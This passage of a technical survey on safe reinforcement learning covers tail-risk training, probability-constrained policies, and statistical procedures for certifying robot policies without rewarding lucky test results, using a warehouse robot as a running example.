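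OQ-SAC's special features were unnecessary on the two tasks where Tetteh and Fleming removed them one at a time. One variant averages all 16 cost quantiles, so the policy trains on mean cost alone, and it returned 2,948 on HalfCheetah and 1,246 on Hopper. The other, which omits the shift in exploratory actions, returned 2,908 and 1,162. Every policy from both variants had a safe tail. On Hopper, where all versions had the same amount of training, both simpler versions had a higher average return than the full method. With only three seeds and standard deviations of 400 to 560, the results can't establish that the simpler versions are better, but they do show that a safe tail did not require training on the tail.

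An even simpler approach is to train a standard algorithm with a lower limit on mean cost. Tetteh and Fleming tried limits of 25, 10 and 5 with one training seed and tested the resulting policies against the tail budget of 25. SAC-Lagrangian produced policies that met the budget on both tasks, with a return of 1,693 on HalfCheetah and 1,000 on Hopper. PPO-Lagrangian reached 1,319 on Hopper with no cost in the worst 10% of episodes, but none of its HalfCheetah policies met the budget.

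OQ-SAC failed on all four navigation tasks, however, with CVaR between 204 and 468 and returns below 5. On PointPush1, its mean cost of 20 was within budget while its CVaR was 204. Tetteh and Fleming report only one value of λ for each of these tasks but seven for HalfCheetah, so the comparison is somewhat uneven.

### Are safe, rewarding episodes the explanation?

Tetteh and Fleming suggest that a policy can have a safe tail and a good return when episodes that are both safe and rewarding are common. In tests of one policy per task, with 200 episodes each, OQ-SAC stayed within budget in 100% of episodes on HalfCheetah and 99.5% on Walker2d. The median return of those episodes was above 2,900 on both tasks. On PointGoal2, the safe episodes had almost no return. On PointButton1, some were rewarding, but they made up only 7% of the test episodes.

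This pattern largely follows from the definition of success. A policy with a safe tail must stay within budget in more than 90% of its test episodes, and if its average return is also high, many of those episodes will normally be rewarding. Finding safe, rewarding episodes in a successful policy therefore doesn't explain why training succeeded.

The idea would be more useful if it could be used to make predictions about policies that still fail. Tetteh and Fleming have some evidence about such policies. One SAC-Lagrangian policy on HalfCheetah had separate groups of low-cost and high-cost episodes, and 85 of its 200 episodes had costs above 250. A policy on PointButton1 had a more even spread of costs. Perhaps training can more easily shift a policy towards a low-cost way of running that it already uses in many episodes. With only one policy per task, this is still only a reasonable hypothesis.

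#### Changing the number of hazards

To vary the difficulty within a single task, Tetteh and Fleming trained OQ-SAC on PointGoal1 with different numbers of hazards. They kept λ at 0.06 and used one training seed.

| Hazards | Return | Episodes with cost at most 25 | Return in those episodes | CVaR, worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.9 | 90% | 28.0 | 40.9 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 94% | −0.4 | 116.2 |
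| 4 | 27.3 | 62% | 27.4 | 82.3 |
| 8 | 26.8 | 34% | 27.7 | 176.9 |
| 16 | 6.8 | 63% | 4.9 | 397.2 |

Apart from the two-hazard policy, CVaR rises with the number of hazards. Return stays near 27 up to eight hazards and then drops. The two-hazard policy failed at the task, probably because of an unlucky training run, but a single seed is not enough to check this. Luck could also have affected any other row.

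The two-hazard policy also shows that the two kinds of risk measure can rank policies very differently. It kept 94% of its episodes within budget, more than any other policy in the table, but the other six episodes had such high costs that its CVaR was 116.2. These figures imply that the six averaged between 177 and 194, more than seven times the budget. The one-hazard policy had ten episodes over budget, but they averaged only 40.9. The two-hazard policy would meet a 7% limit on the chance of exceeding 25 and the one-hazard policy would not, although the one-hazard policy has the lower CVaR and a far higher return. The policies with four and sixteen hazards had almost the same share of episodes within budget, but their CVaRs differ by a factor of almost five.

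No policy in the table had a safe tail, so the experiment does not locate a point at which control becomes impossible. Every run used the same λ. With one hazard, safe and rewarding episodes were already common and the tail was only 16 over budget, so a larger λ might have made it safe. Running the one-hazard case with a larger λ and several seeds would directly test Tetteh and Fleming's explanation.

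As they acknowledge, task type is confounded with the outcome. At least one method succeeded on every locomotion task, and none succeeded on any navigation task. Among other differences, a running robot's cost depends on its own speed, which it can correct at the next step, whereas a navigating robot has to find a safe route through a new layout each time. This difference could explain the results just as well as the frequency of safe, rewarding episodes could. Testing a navigation task with a speed limit, or a running task with obstacles, would help to separate the two explanations.

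### Return against unsafe probability

A plot with unsafe probability on the risk axis is more relevant to the warehouse operator, whose budget limits the chance of any contact. An early example comes from Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2022), whose *Policy Gradients for Probabilistic Constrained Reinforcement Learning* covers training directly with such a limit. They gave what they believed was the first explicit formula for how the probability of a safe episode changes with the policy's parameters. An algorithm using this formula learns about safety only from episodes that are safe from start to finish.

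*Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Subramanian and Paternain, 2023) improved the formula by weighting each action with the estimated probability of staying safe afterwards, so an episode that fails at step 700 still provides information from its first 699 steps. The paper also compared probability limits with the more common limits on cumulative cost.

#### What the theorem proves

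Let u be the average fraction of steps that are unsafe, p the unsafe probability, and T + 1 the number of states in an episode. Consider three limits:

u ≤ δ/(T + 1) ⇒ p ≤ δ ⇒ u ≤ δ.

The first implication is Boole's inequality again. The second holds because a safe episode adds nothing to u, and an unsafe one adds at most 1 before averaging. Each limit therefore allows every policy that the limit to its left allows, so the best achievable return never falls from left to right.

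Write J_count for the best return under the strict limit on the left and J_prob for the best return under the probability limit. A Lagrange multiplier λ for the strict limit bounds how much return could rise if the limit were relaxed all the way from δ/(T + 1) to δ. This gives Chen and colleagues' result:

J_count ≤ J_prob ≤ J_count + λδT/(T + 1).

The theorem shows that replacing the strict limit on unsafe steps with a probability limit never lowers the best achievable return, and it gives an upper bound on the gain. It assumes that the network can represent any policy; a small representation error makes the bound slightly looser. The gain can be zero, and it disappears if only the first unsafe step of each episode has a cost, so the advantage depends on how cost is counted.

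#### What the experiments measured

To see whether training achieves the gain, Chen and colleagues simulated a robot crossing an area with five obstacles in 20 steps. They trained it with different fixed rewards for safety. Some runs rewarded each safe step, and others rewarded only a completely safe episode. They then tested each policy on 500 episodes and plotted average return against the fraction of safe episodes.

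With both kinds of reward, safer policies had lower returns. At the same level of safety, policies trained with a reward for whole safe episodes generally had higher returns than those trained with a reward for each safe step. A second task, with one obstacle, 100 steps and a much simpler policy, gave a similar result. The difference makes sense because a reward for each safe step encourages the robot to shorten a violation even when the episode is already unsafe, which can divert it from increasing its return.

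Chen and colleagues also trained with an adjustable multiplier on the five-obstacle task, with a 5% budget. The multiplier settled at about 20 with the old formula and about 10 with the new one, even though the task and budget were the same. This is another reason not to treat a training multiplier as a measure of how much return is worth giving up to avoid harm.

The next test used a simulated moon lander that had to stay below a speed limit throughout its descent. Chen and colleagues set the risk budget to 5% and trained ten policies per method, with 200 test episodes for each.

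| Training method | Average observed unsafe probability |
|---|---|
| No constraint | 15.7% |
| Cumulative constraint | 11.0% |
| Probability constraint, old formula | 6.7% |
| Probability constraint, new formula | 4.7% |

The old formula gave a similar return to the cumulative constraint, with fewer unsafe episodes. The new formula gave a return close to that of unconstrained training, so most of the risk on this task could be avoided with little loss of return. Training difficulties probably also contributed to the cumulative constraint's weak result. A policy that met the theorem's strict limit would have an unsafe probability of at most 5%. The observed probability was 11.0%, so either training missed that limit or the experiment used a looser one.

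Chen and colleagues' last comparison uses PointGoal1 and CarGoal1, with ten training runs per method. They report a "safety" percentage without defining it for these tasks, so it may be a fraction of steps rather than episodes.

| Method | PointGoal1 return | PointGoal1 safety | CarGoal1 return | CarGoal1 safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 14.8 | 80.6% | 17.7 | 79.9% |
| Cumulative constraint | 5.6 | 89.4% | 7.9 | 89.4% |
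| Probability constraint | 6.8 | 94.3% | 14.6 | 99.1% |

The probability constraint did better than the cumulative one in every column, but its lead in return on PointGoal1 is small compared with the standard deviation of about 6 for each method. On CarGoal1, unconstrained training had a mean safety of 79.88% and a standard deviation of 39.94, which fit almost exactly if a fifth of the results were 0% and the rest were about 99.9%. The figures for the cumulative constraint fit if a tenth were 0% and the rest about 99.3%. If the results were split this way, the typical policy was about equally safe under all three methods, and the probability constraint was safer on average because it avoided complete failures.

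### A humanoid and a drone

Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies in simulation and then ran them on two real robots, a Unitree G1 humanoid and a small Crazyflie drone, with no further training. Their method filters the updates of PPO, a standard training algorithm. Let V be the estimated amount by which the policy exceeds its safety limit (negative if it is within the limit), ∇V the direction in which V increases fastest, and ξ a proposed change to the network's parameters. The filter accepts the change if

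αV + ∇V·ξ + (β/2)‖ξ‖² ≤ 0,

where α and β are positive constants. Otherwise it substitutes the closest change that satisfies the condition. A policy well within its limit can thus move some way towards higher risk, while one at the limit can't move towards it at all.

| | Humanoid | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Walking, squatting, crawling | Flying to a target that changes every 5 seconds |
| Unsafe event | A limit on posture broken, such as a hip height under 0.67 m when walking | Coming within 0.1 m of an obstacle or the edge of the arena |
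| Episode | 10 seconds, 500 decisions | 10 seconds, 1,000 decisions |
| δ | 10% | 5% |
| Simulated steps in training | 520 to 790 million | About 790 million |

Mestres and colleagues plotted reward and the fraction of unsafe episodes during training, over five seeds. On walking, the filtered policies had substantially fewer unsafe episodes than ordinary PPO and eventually reached comparable rewards. On squatting, they were safer than both PPO-Lagrangian and CPO, with performance very similar to PPO-Lagrangian's and better than CPO's. On the drone task, ordinary PPO sacrificed safety for return even though its reward included safety penalties, and increasing the penalties made training unstable.

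However, a simpler method, PPO with a well-chosen penalty, matched the filter's trade-off on squatting. The filter's advantage was that it avoided a search for the right penalty, which saves a good deal of computing if each trial takes hundreds of millions of simulated steps.

The theory says less about these robots than the values of δ suggest. A direct limit on unsafe probability tended to stall learning, so Mestres and colleagues trained on a discounted cumulative cost instead. Meeting that cost limit guarantees an unsafe probability of at most κδ, where

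κ = (1 − γ^(T+1)) / [(T + 1)(1 − γ)γ^T].

Without discounting, κ is 1 and the guaranteed limit on risk is exactly δ. With the paper's discount factor of γ = 0.99, κ is about 30 for the humanoid's 500 steps and about 2,300 for the drone's 1,000 steps. The humanoid's guaranteed limit is then about 300%. Mestres and colleagues describe their guarantees as loose compared with the safety they observed. At these settings the limit is above 100%, so it doesn't restrict the risk at all, and the evidence for safety comes from the simulated episodes.

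The hardware tests show that the policies can control real machines. To prepare for differences between simulation and reality, Mestres and colleagues randomly varied conditions such as contact friction for the humanoid, and drag and command delays for the drone. They report that the real drone avoided obstacles and stayed within the arena, but their description of the experiment doesn't include the number of flights, so it gives no estimate of the real unsafe probability. It is also unknown how much return the policies lose on real hardware in exchange for the extra safety.

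### When a trade-off curve describes the task

Testing a policy shows that its combination of return and risk is achievable, within the error of the test. A gap on the plot means only that no tested policy had that combination. The best points from an experiment are therefore a lower bound on the highest return possible at each level of risk.

We need an upper bound on return at a given risk to claim that the task itself causes the loss of return. Exact calculation can provide this bound for a small problem with known transition probabilities, as in Lu and Yi's finding of a 0.2% loss of return on the power network.

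The structure of a task sometimes suggests an upper bound on return. If HalfCheetah earns reward mainly for running forward, the speed limit caps the return of a policy that never exceeds it. Several values of λ and the simpler variants all gave returns near 2,900, which would fit such a cap. Chen and colleagues' theorem also gives an upper bound, but they calculated the plotted bound from the returns of trained policies. If training fell short of the best return under the cumulative constraint, the true bound could be higher.

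The navigation results have no such bound, and several signs suggest that they mainly reflect the algorithms used. On PointGoal1, the heavily constrained policies seem to do worse than standing still. On Ant, the three methods with safe tails on every seed had average returns ranging from −683 to 2,909, so the choice of method can matter a lot even among safe policies. One run of OQ-SAC with an adjustable λ reached a return of 2,715 during training, but its final policy had a safe tail and a return of −628. Someone who had tried only WCSAC, or only that run, might have concluded that no policy on Ant could be both safe and useful.

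The same caution applies to the warehouse. Between B4 and A5, return falls by 250 points for each unsafe episode avoided, but this figure describes only ten policies from two recipes. If the operator feels pressure to raise the 5% budget because safer policies deliver too little, it is sensible to try a different training method first.

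## Choosing from many candidates without rewarding luck

Trying another training method gives the operator more policies to choose from, but it also raises the chance that an unsafe policy will pass a test by luck. Because the operator chooses among the policies that passed, the chosen policy's test results tend to look better than its later performance.

### Twenty policies that should all fail

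Suppose an operator has 20 policies, each with a true unsafe probability of 6%, and tests each on 200 episodes. The gate passes any policy with an observed rate of at most 5%, which means 10 or fewer unsafe episodes. Each policy passes with a probability of 34.1%, so if the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − (1 − 0.341)^20 = 99.98%.

On average, about seven of the 20 policies pass. The policy with the fewest unsafe episodes has an observed unsafe rate of 3.1% on average, about half its true rate.

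With a 5% risk budget, a gate on the 95% upper bound allows at most 4 unsafe episodes in 200. A policy with a true unsafe rate of 6% passes only 0.6% of the time, but if 20 such policies are tested, there is a 12% chance that at least one passes. If the 20 policies are only just over the budget, that chance rises to 41%. The 95% confidence applies to one policy chosen before the test, but here the operator looks at 20 results and keeps the best.

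*Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) studies the same problem in marketing experiments, where it is known as the winner's curse. It distinguishes the gap between the winner's estimated and true values from regret, which is the loss from not picking the truly best option. In the example, regret is zero because all 20 policies are equally risky, but the safest-looking policy's estimated risk is too low by 2.9 percentage points on average. In the paper's simulations, no correction was best for every purpose. Picking the option with the best observed result did well at limiting regret, but estimating the winner's value often needed another method. For the warehouse, this suggests using all the selection data to choose a policy and getting the evidence of its safety in some other way.

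#### High returns and lucky passes

Choosing by return makes the problem worse when riskier policies earn more. Suppose ten policies have a true unsafe probability of 3% and a return of 100, and ten others have 8% and 110. The simple gate works quite well on each policy, passing the safer ones 96% of the time and the riskier ones only 7%. But the operator picks the passing policy with the highest return, so a riskier policy is chosen whenever at least one of the ten passes by luck, which happens 51% of the time.

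The number of candidates includes every policy or checkpoint whose test results could have led to its selection, even if the operator discarded it without reporting it. If software picks the best of 50 checkpoints by their results on a set of validation episodes, those episodes can't also serve as the safety test for the chosen checkpoint.

### Fresh episodes for the winner

The simplest remedy is to use the existing results to choose a policy, then test it on new episodes. The new episodes had no part in the choice, so the single-policy bound applies again at its full 95% confidence. The operator can use any selection method, including intuition.

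If A5's true rate is 5%, it has a 2.6% chance of passing a fresh test of 200 episodes. Testing the policy with the next-highest return after each failure brings back the original problem, because with 20 policies just over the budget, there is again a 41% chance that one will pass. The operator should decide in advance how many policies may have a final test, and divide the 5% error rate among them.

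It is also better to send a policy that is likely to pass the fresh test. If the observed rates were the true ones, B4 would pass 95% of the time and A1 would pass 28% of the time.

### One correction for all the candidates

The operator can instead keep the original 2,000 episodes and make the test stricter. By Boole's inequality, if each of m over-budget policies passes with probability at most η/m, the chance that any of them passes is at most η. This is called the union-bound or Bonferroni correction. With ten candidates and η = 5%, each policy needs an upper bound at 99.5% confidence.

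| Policy | Unsafe episodes (of 200) | Bound if tested alone (95%) | Bound as one of ten (99.5%) | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B2 | 1 | 2.3% | 3.7% | 90 |
| B4 | 2 | 3.1% | 4.6% | 94 |
| A1 | 6 | 5.8% | 7.6% | 96 |
| A5 | 10 | 8.3% | 10.4% | 104 |

B1 has the same bound as B2, and B3 has the same bound as B4, so B1 to B4 all pass. B5 and all the A policies fail. B4 has the highest return of the four that pass, so the operator installs it.

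The budget rule selected A5 based on observed rates. A5 delivers one more item per episode and may still be within the budget, but the evidence for that is weak. If the extra delivery justifies more testing, the operator can give A5 a new, longer test.

#### Learn then Test

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, turn this approach into a general procedure. They use it to set adjustable parameters of prediction models, such as how confident an image classifier must be before it reports an object. It has three steps:

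1. For each candidate, state the hypothesis that its risk exceeds the limit.
2. Compute a p-value, which for the warehouse is the chance of seeing so few unsafe episodes if the policy's true rate were exactly 5%. It is 0.2% for B4 and 12% for A1.
3. Apply a multiple-testing method that limits the chance of wrongly certifying any candidate, and return the list of certified ones. With the union bound, a candidate passes if its p-value is at most η/m.

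Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − η, every candidate on the list is within the limit. The user can therefore pick any of them, even by comparing returns on the same test data, with no further correction for safety. The chosen candidate's measured return can still overstate its true return. If the list is empty, the procedure certifies no candidate.

The union bound holds even when the tests of different policies are dependent, so the operator can use the same evaluation seeds for every candidate. This makes their returns easier to compare. The episodes within each policy's test must still be independent.

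#### What extra candidates cost

With 200 episodes per policy and a 5% risk budget, a policy can have at most 2 unsafe episodes and still pass if there are 6 to 21 candidates. The limit is 1 for 22 to 123 candidates and 0 for 124 to 1,426. With more than 1,426 candidates, a policy cannot pass even if it has no unsafe episodes.

Longer tests offset the added risk that one of many policies passes by luck, and each policy needs relatively few extra episodes. A policy with no unsafe episodes needs 59 episodes to pass if it is the only candidate, 104 if it is one of 10, 149 if it is one of 100 and 194 if it is one of 1,000. But every candidate needs these episodes, so the total rises from 59 for one candidate to 194,000 for 1,000.

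Concentrating the testing on one policy is often better. With ten candidates and 2,000 episodes in total, the operator could run 200 episodes on each and apply the union bound, but a policy with a true rate of 3% would then pass only 6% of the time. The operator could instead run 100 episodes on each policy to choose one, then use the remaining 1,000 for a fresh test of that policy. If its true rate is 3%, it passes about 94% of the time. If it fails, however, the operator has no approved policy, whereas the union bound can approve several at once.

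### Testing in an order fixed in advance

The correction is unnecessary if the operator fixes the order of the candidates before seeing any test results. The operator then tests the policies in that order, each at the full 5% error rate, and stops at the first failure, approving only the policies that passed.

The procedure can approve an over-budget policy only if the first over-budget policy in the order passes its test, and the chance of that is at most 5%. Policies later in the order can't add to this risk, because the procedure stops at the first failure.

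Suppose the operator uses the number of contacts during training to order the policies as B2, B4, B1, B3, A1, and then the rest. A policy passes if it has at most 4 unsafe episodes. The first four pass, A1 fails with 6, and the operator again chooses B4. If A1 had come first, the procedure would have stopped at once and approved nothing. A bad order is therefore still safe, but it can keep the procedure from approving policies that would have passed.

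The labels A1 to A5 in the example follow the test results, so using them as the order would break the rule. Training seeds give no useful order either, since there is no reason to expect seed 4 to be safer than seed 3. The method works better when the candidates differ in a setting such as a speed cap or a penalty weight. The operator then has good reason to expect the risk to fall as the setting tightens, and can start at the strictest value.

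In their experiments, Angelopoulos and colleagues found that testing candidates in a fixed order certified them much more readily than using the union bound. They also allow several starting points and divide the error rate among them. The warehouse operator could start one sequence for each recipe, each with an error rate of 2.5%, so a failure in recipe A would not stop testing of recipe B.

### An algorithm that may return nothing

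Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, make the safety test part of the learning algorithm. They call such algorithms Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. Let D be the data, a(D) the policy that the algorithm returns, and g a measure that is positive when a policy breaks the safety limit. The algorithm has to satisfy

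P(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − η.

For the warehouse, g(π) would be p(π) − δ, the amount by which the unsafe probability exceeds the budget. The probability in the constraint is over the data, so the constraint limits how often the whole procedure returns a policy that exceeds the budget, accounting for any bias from the search.

The 2019 journal version, *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, sets out the design:

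1. Split the data into two parts.
2. Use the first part to select one candidate that should perform well and is likely to pass the coming safety test.
3. Use the second part to test that candidate.
4. Return the candidate if it passes. Otherwise, return "no solution found".

This resembles a fresh test of the winner, except that the search takes the test into account. It would avoid A5, which is likely to fail the test, even though A5 has the highest return of the candidates whose observed rates are within the budget.

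Thomas and colleagues tested a Seldonian reinforcement-learning algorithm on insulin dosing for simulated patients with type 1 diabetes. The algorithm used data from an initial treatment policy and could replace that policy only if the test showed, with high confidence, that the new one would not make low blood sugar more common. A standard algorithm whose reward penalized low blood sugar often returned policies that made it more common. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it found improvements with one to five months of data.

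There is no known general rule for dividing the data between the search and the test. *Safety Test*, a University of Massachusetts tutorial, uses 40% for the search and 60% for the test, and describes this split as arbitrary. With too little data, the algorithm usually returns no solution. In another tutorial from the university, on predicting numbers within set limits on the error, the chance of getting a solution rose with more data and levelled off at around 80%.

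An operator who gets "no solution found" may want to adjust the training settings and run the algorithm again. If the second attempt reuses the safety data, the operator is choosing based on that data, and the guarantee no longer holds. Each new attempt needs new test episodes, and capping the number of attempts limits the overall error rate.

### Selecting and testing on the same data

A simulator can easily generate new episodes, but a company with one past experiment has only a fixed set of records. Splitting those records between the search and the test leaves less data for each, while a union bound over thousands of policies makes the test very strict.

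*SNPL* (safe noisy policy learning; Cho, Pop and colleagues, 2025) avoids both problems by making the selection partly random. When two policies have almost equal scores, one lucky observation can decide which is chosen. If the algorithm adds random noise while selecting, that observation makes the policy it favors only slightly more likely to be chosen. The selection is then stable, meaning that it depends little on any single observation. The mathematics comes from differential privacy, which limits how much a published result can reveal about one person's record.

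A stable selection depends only slightly on chance patterns in the data, so Cho and colleagues can reuse the whole dataset to test the selected policies, after widening the confidence bounds to allow for the remaining dependence. They then have to correct only for the number of policies on the shortlist. In their exact bounds, with one safety outcome and a 5% error rate, the main error term for m policies is proportional to √(ln(30m)). Correcting for 10,000 policies instead of a shortlist of 5 makes this term about 1.6 times as large, which takes 2.5 times as much data to offset. The adjustment for the remaining dependence reduces this saving.

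In tests on data about which customers should get text messages, Cho and colleagues report that the method detected acceptable policies at rates up to 300% higher than other methods, with gains up to 150% larger. Its advantages were largest with many candidates and small effects in noisy data. The method covers single decisions, where one message does not affect the next customer's circumstances, so it does not apply directly to a robot whose actions change what happens next. An operator with a simulator can usually run new episodes instead, which is simpler.

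### Policies that change after deployment

A warehouse that retrains its robot every month has to choose a policy each time, and the one it deploys affects the data for the next choice. A cautious policy, for example, collects few records of driving close to a forklift.

Guo, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning*, address this for single-step decisions. At each round, they have a set of versions of the new policy, which may differ in how randomly they act. They reweight past data to estimate the risk of each version. The estimates have errors, so they consider the largest underestimate across the whole set:

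T = max over candidates of (true risk − estimated risk).

Let q be a margin that T stays below with 95% probability. Adding q to every estimate gives upper bounds that hold for all the candidates at once, so the agent can choose any candidate whose bound is within the limit. If none qualifies, the agent uses a fallback policy that Guo and colleagues assume is already known to be safe.

Similar policies tend to have similar errors because their estimates come from the same data. The largest error among 20 similar policies may be only slightly larger than the error for one, so the margin q can be smaller than the one from a union bound. Because q isn't known exactly, Guo and colleagues estimate it by repeatedly reweighting the observations at random and measuring how much the risk estimates change. Their guarantee is therefore approximate and relies on large samples. It also applies to each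 round separately, so with a 5% error rate, an average of one policy in 20 rounds could exceed the limit.

#### A budget for bad updates

Zhou, Li and Zhu (2026), in *Safe Meta-Policy Design with Risk Control*, set a budget for the expected number of unsafe updates over all rounds. An update is unsafe if the new policy has a lower average value than the one it replaces. Their meta-policy is a schedule, fixed in advance, of when to replace the deployed policy with the newest one.

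The expected number of bad updates is the sum of each update's chance of being worse than its predecessor, whether or not the updates are independent. If each monthly update has a 3% chance of being worse, the expected number over twelve updates is 0.36, which counts against the budget. If waiting for three months of data reduces the chance to 1%, four updates use only 0.04, but the warehouse runs older policies for longer. Zhou and colleagues estimate these chances and the value of each policy from past training histories, then search for the schedule with the highest value within the budget. Under their model of steady but noisy improvement, each halving of the budget adds about the same amount to the waiting time.

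Each new policy is compared only with the previous one. If value means avoiding contacts, an update that lowers the share of episodes with contacts from 17% to 16% counts as safe, so the warehouse would still need its 5% limit.

Searching many schedules can reward luck, because the search favors high-value schedules whose estimated risk fits the budget, including those whose risk has been underestimated. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a schedule's true risk can exceed the budget even when its estimated risk does not, and that controlling the true risk requires allowing for estimation error.

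### A certificate for training data

*Certified Safety Curation* (Haroon and Fleming, 2026) applies Learn then Test before a policy exists, using recorded episodes without cost measurements. A person judges which of two short clips looks safer, and labels 200 whole episodes by whether their cost exceeded the budget. In the experiments, the benchmark's own cost function provides these judgments instead.

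A network trained on the comparisons gives each recorded episode a safety score. Haroon and Fleming then use the 200 labels to test a series of score thresholds in a fixed order, from strictest to loosest. They keep the last threshold that passes before the first failure and train a policy to imitate the episodes above it. At their main setting, the procedure has at most a 10% chance of certifying a selection in which more than 25% of the episodes are over budget. If even the strictest threshold fails, the procedure returns a cautious selection marked as uncertified.

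The certificate covers the training data, so a policy trained on certified data can still be unsafe. On the Swimmer task, 14.5% of the selected episodes were over budget, well within the 25% limit, but the resulting policies had a mean cost of 58.9 against a budget of 20. The procedure issued certificates on four of 15 tasks, but the policies had acceptable mean costs on 12, so policies without a certificate were often still acceptable.

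#### Ignoring a refusal

When a selection of episodes is certified, Haroon and Fleming can safely keep only the half with the highest returns, which gives the policy more rewarding behaviour to imitate. On the Hopper task, the procedure gave no certification, and the policies trained on the cautious selection had a mean cost of 3. When Haroon and Fleming kept the high-return half anyway, the mean cost rose to 82, about four times the budget of 20.

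The cause is the same as in the example of the ten safer and ten riskier policies. The Hopper selection still contained many unsafe episodes, and because those tended to have higher returns, choosing by return raised their share.

#### When certificates are rare

The 10% limit applies to the chance that the procedure issues a certificate and that certificate is wrong. The share of issued certificates that are wrong can be higher than 10%. On the Ant task, the procedure met its guarantee because it issued a certificate in fewer than 1% of repeated draws of the 200 labels, but every one of those certificates was wrong.

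Dividing the error rate by the chance of certification gives an upper limit on the share of wrong certificates. If a procedure with a 10% error rate certifies 80% of the time, at most one certificate in eight is wrong. If it certifies 12% of the time, the limit is 83%. Haroon and Fleming estimate the chance of certification from the labels they already have and report it with the certificate. A warehouse operator whose candidates nearly always fail has the same reason to be suspicious of a rare pass.

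### More candidates and a flawed safety check

All these remedies deal with chance in the test results. A simulator can also be inaccurate, and then a longer search can find policies or actions that look safe only because of the simulator's errors.

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with single actions. A simulated robot followed written instructions, such as putting an apple on a plate. At each decision, its policy proposed N short sequences of movements. A checker simulated them, scored their safety and progress, and picked the highest-scoring one. The researchers deliberately introduced errors into the checker, either misplacing objects by about 10 cm or making the simulated arm respond too strongly or too weakly. They ran 60 tasks, with ten attempts at each.

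| Checker | Candidates | Safe completions | Attempts with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None needed | 1 | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| Accurate | 75 | 49.8% | 4.5% |
| Flawed (average of three kinds) | 75 | 47.0% | 9.1% |

Choosing from 75 candidates more than halved the violations when the checker was accurate, but most of that benefit disappeared when it was flawed. On average the flawed checker was still slightly better than none, but in some tasks a longer search did harm. In one group of tasks near human hands, where the checker's simulated arm responded too strongly, going from 30 to 75 candidates raised violations from 10% to 18%. Khattar and colleagues picked out this group because it showed the effect clearly.

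They also tried a rule much like the warehouse budget rule, which discards every action the checker predicts to be unsafe and takes the one with the most progress from the rest. With misplaced objects, the number of decisions where this rule chose an unsafe action rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75. The number may have risen partly because the count leaves out decisions where no candidate looked safe, and those are less common when there are more candidates.

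Choosing at random among the high-scoring actions, instead of always taking the top one, helped in some cases. When the simulated arm responded too weakly, choosing at random reduced violations from 7.8% to 5.2%. No single amount of randomness worked best for every kind of error.

An operator choosing among whole policies can also select one that depends on a simulator's errors. If simulated forklift drivers always brake, a search over hundreds of policies may favour one that relies on their braking. Neither fresh episodes in that simulator nor a union bound would reveal the problem. The selected policy's final test therefore needs to include drivers who sometimes fail to brake, first in a better simulator and then in supervised trials on the real floor.

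## How a pass-fail gate hides differences between training seeds

A final test on a real floor can show whether one policy is safe enough to install, but an operator approving a training recipe has to judge policies that have not been trained yet, usually from a single figure. In the warehouse example, both recipes had contacts in 4.0% of their test episodes overall, so both pass a 5% gate. The worst policy from recipe A had contacts in 5.0% of its episodes, but the worst from recipe B had them in 17.0%.

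### Five summaries of the same tests

Suppose a recipe has produced m policies, one per training seed, with observed unsafe probabilities p̂₁ to p̂ₘ. A gate reduces these to one summary S and compares it with the limit:

pass if S(p̂₁, …, p̂ₘ) ≤ δ.

The choice of S matters a great deal, because each summary discards something different.

| Summary | Recipe A | Recipe B | What it discards |
|---|---|---|---|
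| Pooled fraction of unsafe episodes | 4.0% | 4.0% | Which policy produced each episode |
| Mean over seeds | 4.0% | 4.0% | How the policies' rates are spread |
| Interquartile mean | 4.0% | 0.8% | The best and worst policies |
| Policies at or below 5% | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | How far each policy is from the limit |
| Worst seed | 5.0% | 17.0% | All the other policies |

The interquartile mean drops the best and worst quarters of the runs and averages the rest. With five policies, it drops one at each end. It is useful for comparing returns because one outlier hardly affects it. In a safety gate, however, the outlier may be the policy that hurts somebody. By this measure, B looks almost five times safer than A because the calculation leaves out B5.

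The pooled fraction equals the mean over seeds here only because every policy had 200 episodes. If the operator had stopped testing B5 halfway, after 17 unsafe episodes in 100, the mean over seeds would still be 4.0%, but the pooled fraction would fall to 2.6%. It is sensible to stop testing an obviously bad policy early, but with a pooled gate this makes the recipe look safer.

A more sophisticated statistic does not help if it uses only the pooled episodes. With a cost of 1 for an unsafe episode and 0 for a safe one, each recipe produces the same list of 40 ones and 960 zeros, so the mean, the CVaR and every other statistic calculated from the list are the same for both recipes. The gate can distinguish them only if its data show which policy produced each episode.

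### The episode tail and the seed tail

A recipe can be dangerous because its policies have some very bad episodes (each policy's episode tail) or because it sometimes produces a very bad policy (the recipe's seed tail).

C and D are two more invented recipes. Every policy from C has a cost of 100 in a tenth of its episodes and 0 in the rest. Nine out of ten policies from D never incur any cost, and the tenth has a cost of 100 in every episode. Over many policies, the worst 10% of pooled episodes average 100 for both recipes. The operator can remove the danger from D by running each new policy for a few episodes and discarding the bad ones, but has to change the training for C because every policy has the same problem.

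In 2019, Chan and colleagues proposed measuring the two tails separately, with one CVaR over repeated episodes of a fixed policy and another over the final performance of separate training runs.

Hou and colleagues trained seven methods, including their own BCPPO, on five tasks with five seeds each, for a total of 175 runs, and tested every final policy on 20 episodes. The cost was a small penalty for large actions plus an occasional spike when the robot's observations passed a threshold. They describe this cost as a stress test, not a model of a physical hazard.

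Of the 175 policies, 18 met the budget on mean cost but exceeded it on CVaR over the worst 5% of episodes. With 20 episodes, the worst 5% is the single highest-cost episode, so a different set of test episodes could easily change the count. A policy with a 2% chance of a disastrous episode would get through 20 episodes without one about two-thirds of the time.

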